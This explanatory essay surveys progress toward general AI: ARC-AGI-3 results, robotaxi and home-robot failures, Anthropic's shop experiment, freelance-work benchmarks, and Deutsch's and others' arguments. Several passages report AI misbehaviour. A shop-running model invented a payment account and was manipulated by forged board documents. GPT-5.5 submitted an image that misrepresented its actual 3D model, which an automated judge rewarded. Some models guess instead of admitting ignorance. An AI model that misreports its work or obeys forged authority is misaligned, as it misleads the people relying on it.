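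The foundation defends the standard harness because the harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to win with its own notes. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without having to write it down before each move. Still, a system that understood what it would need later should be able to write good enough notes, and Astra lost more than a third of the available score when it had to write them.

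### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in a compact code that it made up as it went along. In one game it recorded the lengths of several movable parts and then a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is a part's colour. In another it noted its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Earlier models had used similar shorthand, but Astra's was more precise and more compact. Its notes described the game's own objects and rules, whereas GPT-5.5 had kept referring to Tetris and Pong.

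In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then added the rules for fighting and a model of how the guards moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had needed a check like this in ka59, where it finished a level while relying on a false theory and kept that theory for the next level.

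With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI systems, because it thought an AI might solve a game but would need far more exploration. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail or, once they have worked out the rules, to play about as efficiently as people.

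Astra cost much more than the human players. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human players were paid about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. They succeeded in 42% of attempts on the public games, so each completed game cost roughly $35, a tenth of Astra's cost. The private games are harder, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller. Most of what the foundation paid people was for their time. It estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

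### What a perfect score means

These results refute the claim that AI can't learn an unfamiliar task unless someone supplies the rules and the goal. They also make it harder to defend a view Chollet and his colleagues held in January, that AI reasoning depends on how well training has covered the subject, while human reasoning does not. The private games were new and needed almost no factual knowledge. To keep that view, Chollet and his colleagues would have to show that training had covered these games in some other way.

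Astra may have been trained on similar games. The foundation released three preview games in July 2025, so developers had a year to generate thousands of imitations before Astra appeared. The paper on ARC-AGI-3 warned of this. Some models also do much worse on the games than their other scores suggest. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. That might be because its developers didn't train it on similar games, or because it is worse at exploring and remembering.

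Other evidence suggests that imitation games are at most part of the explanation. Preserving GPT-5.6's reasoning nearly tripled its score without any training, so models already had more of the necessary ability than the early results showed. Small systems also improved quickly. Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition, which uses the most closely guarded games, with a score of 72.56%. Its entry at the end of June was an openly available model with 27 billion weights that played by writing and running code. ARC Prize reports that the team found the model played better when it improvised than when it used tools they had designed by hand. But they had built the system for this test, so some of its success reflects their understanding of the games.

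Even if Astra did train on similar games, it still had to work out the rules of each private game for itself. But such training matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence, because his formula divides by both the prior knowledge a system brings and the experience it needs. The ARC-AGI-3 score measures only the experience needed within the game. A person who had played 10,000 similar games would also need fewer actions than a beginner, and nobody would attribute the whole difference to intelligence. Astra has beaten people on the part of the definition that the test measures, but it is unknown whether it learns more efficiently than they do overall.

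The games are also still closed worlds, although the player starts without a description of them. The foundation says they have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Unlike in the hardware shop, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a winning condition.

For these reasons, the foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress but not AGI. This is consistent with its statement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet's own criterion, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Such tasks now stay hard for much less time. ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI for about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months.

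The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. These tasks will be harder to score than a game, where the designers decide in advance what counts as winning. If the designers already know the idea that solves a task, the test shows only whether a system can rediscover it. Otherwise, someone has to judge afterwards whether the system's idea is new and good.

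## How do AI systems cope with the open world today?

ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, though nobody explains them to the player. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks today's AI fails when it moves from tidy settings to the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at a conference in July 2026 he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for data from cameras and other sensors. His examples of what is missing are fully autonomous cars, a domestic robot that does a new chore the first time someone asks, and any robot as capable as a cat.

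LeCun had made much the same case at Davos in January. He said that language models succeed because "language is easy", and that current systems lack a world model good enough to predict the consequences of their actions (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). But people fail at some of the tasks too, and a machine can also fail because its gripper is weak, its memory is short, its budget runs out or the law forbids what it is trying to do.

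### Self-driving cars and rare events

LeCun's complaint was about "level-five" cars, and he is right that nobody has built one. On the car industry's scale, a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. A level 4 car drives itself only in places and conditions its makers have approved. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In July 2026 Waymo said that anyone could hail one in more than ten cities and it would soon start driverless trips in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

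According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone occurred at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the same distance, that is about three such crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common.

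Waymo produced this comparison itself and acknowledges that no perfect one exists. It adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and left out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The gap in serious crashes is too wide for these limits to explain, at least on the streets where Waymo operates.

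Rare events are the usual explanation for why level 5 is so much harder. If something happens once every N miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is 1 − e^(−m/N). Driving N miles gives a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3N miles. For an event that happens once every 100 million miles, a 95% chance takes about 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo's total mileage.

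There are also a great many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 10,000, each occurring on average once every 100 million miles. A car would then encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 271 million miles, the fleet would still not have encountered about 660 of the kinds, and it would encounter one of those about every 150,000 miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, or over half a million a day, so the fleet would encounter a new kind of event three or four times a day.

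A person who drives 900,000 miles in a lifetime would meet about 90 of these events, nearly all for the first time, so people can't be relying on practice with each kind. A driver who has never seen a piano fall off a lorry still knows that pianos are heavy and that someone may run into the road to look at it. Developers can't simulate every event like this, so they also program self-driving cars to slow down, stop or ask for help when unsure.

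Crash figures are a poor measure of how well a self-driving car interprets its surroundings, because stopping is usually safe on a city street. A robotaxi that stops in front of a funeral procession and blocks the street hurts nobody, so the failure doesn't appear in injury statistics.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark. According to Fortune (2025), some Waymo cars stopped at the lights with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of the intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve round them. Waymo suspended its service.

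Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing, and Hoodline (2025) reports that these requests created a backlog. Suppose a car requests confirmation at one dark light in 50. On an ordinary day, when only a few lights are out, the staff would hardly notice the requests. At 7,000 lights they would get 140, many within minutes of one another, and every waiting car holds up the traffic around it.

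The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car can't get an answer from the staff without a connection. Each element of the situation was familiar to the software, but the designers had apparently not prepared for all of them to occur at once, to hundreds of cars that depended on the same people. Waymo responded with a software update to make its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", according to O'Kane's *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* (2025). This should reduce the number of requests to staff, but it means relying on the car's own decisions more often.

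Some of Waymo's later problems involved common situations. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company issued a software fix in November 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* states that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, though Waymo's original recall filing reported no collisions. Novelty is a poor explanation for these failures, because every American learner driver has to know the rule about school buses. Human drivers break the rule too, and a national association of school transport officials estimates that American drivers illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year.

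In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways until it had a final fix. These failures are closer to what LeCun has in mind. Road crews arrange cones differently at every site, and an officer's wave can mean "stop" or "go", or be meant for the car behind, depending on the situation.

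In the same month, heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November, at least two Waymos got stuck, and the company paused its service across the Bay Area, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Human drivers also misjudge deep water and stall in it. Waymo's staff, rather than its cars, had anticipated the danger, following the storm's approach and reducing the fleet beforehand.

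### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Home robots have achieved less, although they can now do some chores in homes they weren't trained in. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained a cheap wheeled robot with one arm on five skills, including opening drawers and picking up paper bags. It succeeded 90% of the time in new places with new objects. Each skill had its own network. A separate AI model checked the result, and the robot tried again if it had failed.

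Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, attempted longer chores in *π0.5* (2025). Its robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time in homes that were not in its training data, when told, for example, to put the dishes in the sink. The company trained it on about 400 hours of data from similar robots in roughly 100 homes, plus a much larger amount from other robots and the internet. In tests, the robot did better in new homes when its training data covered more homes. With about 100, it did roughly as well as a version trained in the test homes.

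The paper reports failures with several different causes. The robot had trouble with drawer handles because they were unfamiliar, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Because of where its cameras were, its own arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe up. It also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, which suggests that it kept too little track of what it had already done.

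By November 2025 the company had a robot that folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It had improved through practice, including corrections from people who took over the controls when it made a mistake.

None of this quite meets LeCun's challenge, because the homes and objects were new but the chores were not. A robot that has learned to put away dishes in 100 kitchens faces new instances and combinations in the 101st. LeCun wants it to do something nobody trained it for, such as watering the plants while the owner is away, but not the plastic one. In October 2025, 1X began selling a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000. Owners could book a 1X employee to control it remotely for chores it didn't know. When Joanna Stern tried NEO for the *Wall Street Journal* before its release, a person controlled it the whole time, and loading three items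 into a dishwasher took five minutes. The operator understood dishwashers, so much of that delay came from the robot's body and controls.

General-purpose models may help with the understanding. Anthropic tested language models on RoboDojo Sim, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. These scores are hard to reconcile with LeCun's "completely useless", but a simulator leaves out slippery plates, worn motors and many other things that make real kitchens difficult.

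The comparison with a cat is harder to check, because nobody has defined a test for it. Legged robots already match animals at some things. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported that their four-legged robot finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. But a cat can leap onto an unfamiliar shelf, land among the ornaments and remember the next day where the warm spot was, and no known robot combines these abilities. A cat also has hundreds of muscles, sensitive skin and whiskers, and gets a day's energy from a bowl of food, so the comparison depends on materials and batteries as well as intelligence.

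### A real shop

Project Vend was a real version of the imaginary hardware shop, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and talked to customers by text message, while employees of the testing company Andon Labs did the physical work of filling the fridge. Claude's harness included a place to keep notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to take in at once.

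In the first trial, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month, and the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claude said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claude stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

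A sensible teenager would have avoided most of these mistakes. The request for metal cubes was unusual, but the familiar rule that a shop should charge more than it pays still applied. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please, and that better tools and instructions would prevent many of the errors.

The second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025, largely bore this out. Newer models ran the business with a customer database, better records of what each item had cost, and a procedure that made Claude check prices and delivery times before committing. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks that ended in a loss became rare. Anthropic had changed the models, tools and procedures together, so it can't say exactly how much each contributed, but it thought the procedures mattered a great deal.

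Customers still found situations the procedures didn't cover. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI managers liked the idea until someone told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading onion futures. A language model can explain that law if asked, but the managers didn't recognise on their own that it applied. This is the problem of relevance that Dreyfus and Fodor raised, though few human shopkeepers would have thought of the law either.

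Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar machine in their office, deliberately caused more damage. They persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and showed it forged documents from a supposed board of directors. The machine lost more than $1,000. People also fall for forged documents, but an employee who has given away a games console normally remembers the consequences, while the model could use that experience later only if it was recorded in its notes.

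### Freelance and office work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI can do paid work that arrives as a set of files. Its 240 projects come from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, who spent an average of 28.9 hours on each. One project requires a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another requires a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

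When the test appeared in late 2025, the best system, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). In November, according to Hinchcliffe, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

Better test conditions account for some of the early rise. The first systems could spend up to $30 per project. By the July tests, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models also had up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second copy of the model criticised each draft as a demanding client would, because the first copy tended to overrate its own work.

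Little in the list of failures suggests that novelty caused them. Scale Labs analysed the early results and found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files (a project could have more than one fault). The projects included familiar requests, such as an advertisement for a tree surgeon. The models mostly lacked craft and skill with professional software, as do most people, who couldn't model a ring in 3D either. The AI also didn't fail more often on projects that took the professionals longer. In July the models still couldn't transcribe music or try out a fast-moving game, though someone with the skill could do either quickly.

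This kind of work also lacks the quick, reliable check that helped AI so much in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator that didn't show its actual 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, which AI systems were still weak at. A developer who used such a judge to train an AI system would partly be rewarding misleading submissions like this one.

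The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client and projects whose success takes months to measure. This excludes much of what makes real work open-ended, such as clients who change their minds halfway through or turn out to have wanted something else.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to put some of this context back by testing models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the newer models Epoch tested in November, including those two, met the standard it expects of an employee. By contrast,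 *The Epoch Brief* reports that in the strategy game Slay the Spire, the best models had gone from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months.

### Recognising ignorance

A worker who notices that she doesn't understand something new can limit the damage. This ability is separate from solving the problem, and leading models differ widely in one simple form of it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. In autumn 2026, it measured how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

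Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. If the first guesses at Astra's rate, it gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second guesses at Argon's rate, it gives one or two wrong answers, which is fewer than 3% of its total. The two models know the same amount, but only the second is safe to use without checking every answer. Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can evidently be good at working out unfamiliar games without being cautious about facts.

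A system can achieve a low error rate by refusing to answer anything, so the rate means little without the number of correct answers. How cautious a system should be depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, guessing is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, as it easily might for a car entering an intersection, the chance has to be above 99%.

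Waymo's cars acted in line with this reasoning when they requested confirmation at dark traffic lights, but they still blocked the streets because nobody was free to answer. A person would probably have edged forward, caught another driver's eye and gone when he waved. Declining to answer is enough in a quiz, but in traffic a system also needs something sensible to do while it is unsure. The quiz also doesn't test whether a system can notice that it has misread a situation, because each question specifies what the model is supposed to know. The shop's managers had nothing to alert them that there was a question about onions.

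## Why do some think a single idea is missing, and does the argument hold?

The robotaxis, home robots and shopkeeping models failed for different reasons, and engineers have fixed many of the faults one at a time. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, doubts that such repairs lead towards human-level AI. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch argued that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Deutsch thinks people have an ability that no program yet has, and that programmers may be only one idea away from programming it.

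### Deutsch's essay

Deutsch made his case in 2012 in *Creative blocks*, an essay for *Aeon*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published an abridged version. He first argues that human-level AI must be possible. He says he proved from quantum theory in the 1980s that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does.

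Yet Deutsch thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and he blamed a mistaken theory of knowledge. The theory is that people arrive at ideas by induction, generalising from repeated experience. Deutsch had seen thousands of dates beginning with "19" and no exceptions, but he expected the change to "20" because he understood how calendars work. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), as in the earlier essay, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are "bold conjectures" that evidence can test but not produce. On this view, people guess at explanations, then criticise the guesses and discard the bad ones.

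Deutsch argues that nobody knows how to program the ability to create new explanations. You can specify the right output for every input to a temperature converter, but you can't give a program a list of acceptable explanations of dark matter, because an explanation on the list would no longer be new. You also couldn't breed programs at random and keep the most intelligent, since the judge would need the ability you were trying to create. Deutsch considers this ability the mark of a person, so he thinks an AGI would have rights and that teaching it would be education rather than programming.

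His last step starts with humans' ability to create explanations, which apes lack. Gorillas, for example, copy useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. The information that gives humans this ability must therefore be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes it is plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

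Few AI researchers would dispute that human-level AI is possible in principle, but "enough time and memory" can mean an impractical amount. Deutsch often points out that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, so a chip that does 10 million operations a second would take over five hours per token and about a month to write a paragraph. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, suggests that a machine that much slower may be less intelligent, even if it can run the same program.

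The calendar example refutes only a crude kind of induction. A learner that has seen nothing but "19" has no reason to expect "20", but one that has also seen 1899 followed by 1900, or has learned to count, will get it right. So the example shows that good predictions depend on background knowledge, but not that a system can't learn that knowledge from data.

The argument about specification has held up less well. A proof checker can verify a correct proof that nobody has thought of, so a programmer can specify the test without knowing the answer. Producing conjectures is also easy. In principle, a computer could list every possible 1,000-bit program and compare each with the data, but there are about 10^301 of them, far too many to test. In 2012, programmers lacked a way to guess well. Deutsch's point still has some force for explanations that no program can reliably check.

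### His view of language models

Deutsch has not changed his mind since language models became popular. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast from September 2025, he said that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and were heading in "a great direction", but one "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He called mental arithmetic, which has a fixed objective, mindless, and contrasted it with gardening, where people figure out what the garden should be as they work on it.

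When asked what progress would look like, he said it would be a book or paper that explained what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine. Someone could then use that explanation to write the program.

That same month, Deutsch discussed a different test with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory, and could describe how it did so and why it chose the problem. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Deutsch agreed that this would be a sufficient test of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*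 quotes his reason, that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

The two answers are hard to reconcile. If GPT-8 passed Altman's test, AGI would exist even though nobody had published the theory Deutsch is waiting for. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of it, and training can produce abilities that developers don't understand, as AlphaZero's chess concepts show.

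The Riemann proof would fail the test, because the problem had been famous for more than a century and Alpöge steered the search. But the part of the test about choosing the problem measures initiative rather than the ability to explain. A doctoral student whose supervisor assigns her a problem can still solve it creatively.

### How much can a small genetic difference show?

Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million of roughly three billion letters, not counting longer insertions, deletions and rearrangements. A compact list of the position and letter of each difference would take about 40 megabytes. Around half of the differences arose in the human lineage. Listing those would take about 20 megabytes, and most of them probably have no effect on the mind.

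This limit means that the genetic changes between our common ancestor and us contain less information than the weights of a large language model. But 20 megabytes can hold the text of about 30 novels. AlphaZero's loss formula fits on one line, so the human differences could contain thousands of ideas of that size. Deutsch's argument shows that the recipe is short compared with the whole genome, but not that it consists of one idea.

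A small genetic change can also have a large effect by enlarging something that already exists. Humans have a gene called ARHGAP11B that chimpanzees lack, and its effect on the brain depends on a single changed DNA letter. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues reported that marmoset fetuses given the gene grew a larger neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the change would have affected the animals' abilities. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. People may therefore differ from apes mainly in having more of the same machinery. Deutsch could reply that a new kind of program needed a larger brain to run on, and the neuron counts don't rule that out.

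People learn much of what they can do, rather than inheriting it in their genes. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right, compared with about a third for the apes. The children's advantage came mainly from their ability to learn from other people, which later gives them access to what those people know.

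Deutsch himself gives culture a central role, arguing in the Sana podcast that creativity evolved so that people could acquire complicated knowledge from others. A child who copies someone making a campfire has to guess what each action is for, because repeating the movements won't work with different wood. Deutsch thinks Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* had this ability too, yet hardly anyone used it to invent anything for hundreds of thousands of years. If he is right, early humans had the crucial program but showed few outward signs of it. The lack of such signs in a machine would then be weaker evidence that it lacks the program.

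Finally, the genetic argument is about the distance from an ape to a person, but programmers start from a computer. If intelligence has four necessary components and apes have three of them, discovering the fourth won't help someone who can't build the others. In 2012 nobody could program a chimpanzee's ability to climb, judge distances and get along with other chimpanzees. Language models have since learned to do advanced mathematics without first acquiring those skills, so what they lack may have little to do with what apes lack.

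### Many parts

Marvin Minsky rejected the search for a single principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, one process decides where to start, another adds blocks and a third decides when to stop. The process that adds blocks relies on others to find each block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick" and attributed intelligence to the variety of these processes.

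The economist Robin Hanson drew a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that most progress comes from many small improvements, and that AI would probably be no exception. He thought a mind needs a great deal of knowledge and many specialised tools, so a single insight about its overall design was unlikely to put any team far ahead of the others.

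In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker told Deutsch he didn't see why one "magic algorithm" should do everything, when bodies and technologies are full of specialised parts. Deutsch replied that nobody can predict what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900 no one would have guessed that uranium's properties would help to generate electricity, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

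That is a good reason not to limit the subjects a system can think about, but the ability to think about any subject could still come from many parts working together. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Science already works like this, since no single scientist could build a particle accelerator and interpret all its results.

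Both sides could also be right, Minsky about the finished mind and Deutsch about the method that produces it. A trained network, for example, can contain a vast number of specialised mechanisms even though its developers used a short training rule to create them.

### What past progress in AI looks like

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how much of the field's recent progress came from a few innovations. An earlier study had estimated that, because of better algorithms, training a language model to a given level of performance took 1/22,000 as much computation in 2023 as in 2012.

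Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining ones contributed less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain depended on size. The transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced an older network, the LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. Its advantage is modest in small models but grows with the amount of computation. If an advantage starts at a factor of 2 and doubles with each tenfold increase in computation, it reaches 512 after eight such increases. The researchers extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and could account for a 6,930-fold gain. They attributed about nine-tenths of the progress to two changes, the transformer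 and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

This is evidence against Hanson's picture of many small steps, at least for large models, but it supports Deutsch less than it seems to. The study measured how much computation a network needs to learn to predict text, whereas Deutsch means an idea without which no amount of computation would be enough. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the models the researchers trained, and it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

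The transformer may not count as one idea either. Its inventors combined attention with methods for training deep networks that other researchers had published between 2014 and 2016. Whether that was one large step or several small ones depends on what we count as a single step, as it does with patents.

### Is scale enough?

Others think the important ideas are already known. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that the most effective methods in AI have been general ones that improve as computers get faster. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into programs, which helped at first but later limited progress. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how experts think, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that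 seem to improve without limit. He agreed with Minsky that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and concluded that developers should build in only methods that can discover those contents.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a stronger version of this view. In a 2017 document, he described the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, such as the amount of computation, the quantity and variety of data, the length of training, and a goal that a system can keep getting better at. On this view, an innovation like the transformer matters mainly because it removes an obstacle to using more computation.

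The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 offer some evidence about both versions. Scores rose sharply only when systems began to adapt to each puzzle, not when developers made the models larger, which counts against the simple belief that larger models are enough. But the new method was general and improved with more computation, as Sutton would have expected. He has never claimed that researchers have found every general method they need, and he thinks that generators trained only on examples lack something essential.

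The heads of other leading laboratories have taken positions in between. Altman said in 2023 that "we need another breakthrough", according to The Decoder. In an interview published by CMSWire, Demis Hassabis leaned towards thinking that AGI needs one or two more big innovations, perhaps in areas like memory and planning. But he was certain that large models would be a key component.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

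In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from universities, in a report on the future of AI research. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Companies sounded far more confident. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported the same month that Altman saw AGI "coming into view".

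People often cite the survey as support for the claim that an idea is missing, but respondents weren't asked how many ideas are missing. A researcher who expected AGI to require 50 separate advances would have given the same answer as Deutsch. The respondents were also not a random sample of AI researchers, and academics may be more sceptical of scaling because few of them can afford it.

Since then, AI systems have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Whether this counts against the majority depends on what "current AI approaches" covers. Developers had already released language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, and much of the later progress came from extending that method. Anyone who thought the phrase included this method should now be more optimistic about scaling, though those who took it to mean only bigger models trained on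 more text can say that the progress required something else. The majority's prediction was about AGI, however, and the models of November 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that nothing essential is missing. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that we should ask no more of a machine than of a person. No individual can do everything, and people also misremember things and make confident mistakes.

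Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they proposed. The first is ordinary conversation, for which she cites an experiment where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance in several fields, including gold-medal results at olympiads. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels. The mathematical results later in the year at least bring models closer to the third.

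The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, on Daily Nous, that good answers don't prove intelligence. In principle, a giant table could store a suitable reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. No one could build it, because there are more than 10^1,400 possible messages of 1,000 characters, even with only 26 letters and a space. Maudlin uses the example to argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes, and that we trust a person's answers partly because we know they come from a human brain. This is a fair point about the definition, but a language model is far too small to store all its replies. It must produce most of them by some more general method, and we can learn little from the table about whether that method is intelligent.

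Other commenters complain that the argument changes its standard partway through. Daniel Story notes that the definition covers almost everything people can do with their minds, which arguably includes controlling a body, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss the need for a body as a human-centred bias. Chen and colleagues also accept that today's models don't set their own goals, but argue that the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Deutsch would reject that comparison because he regards choosing problems as the main part of thinking.

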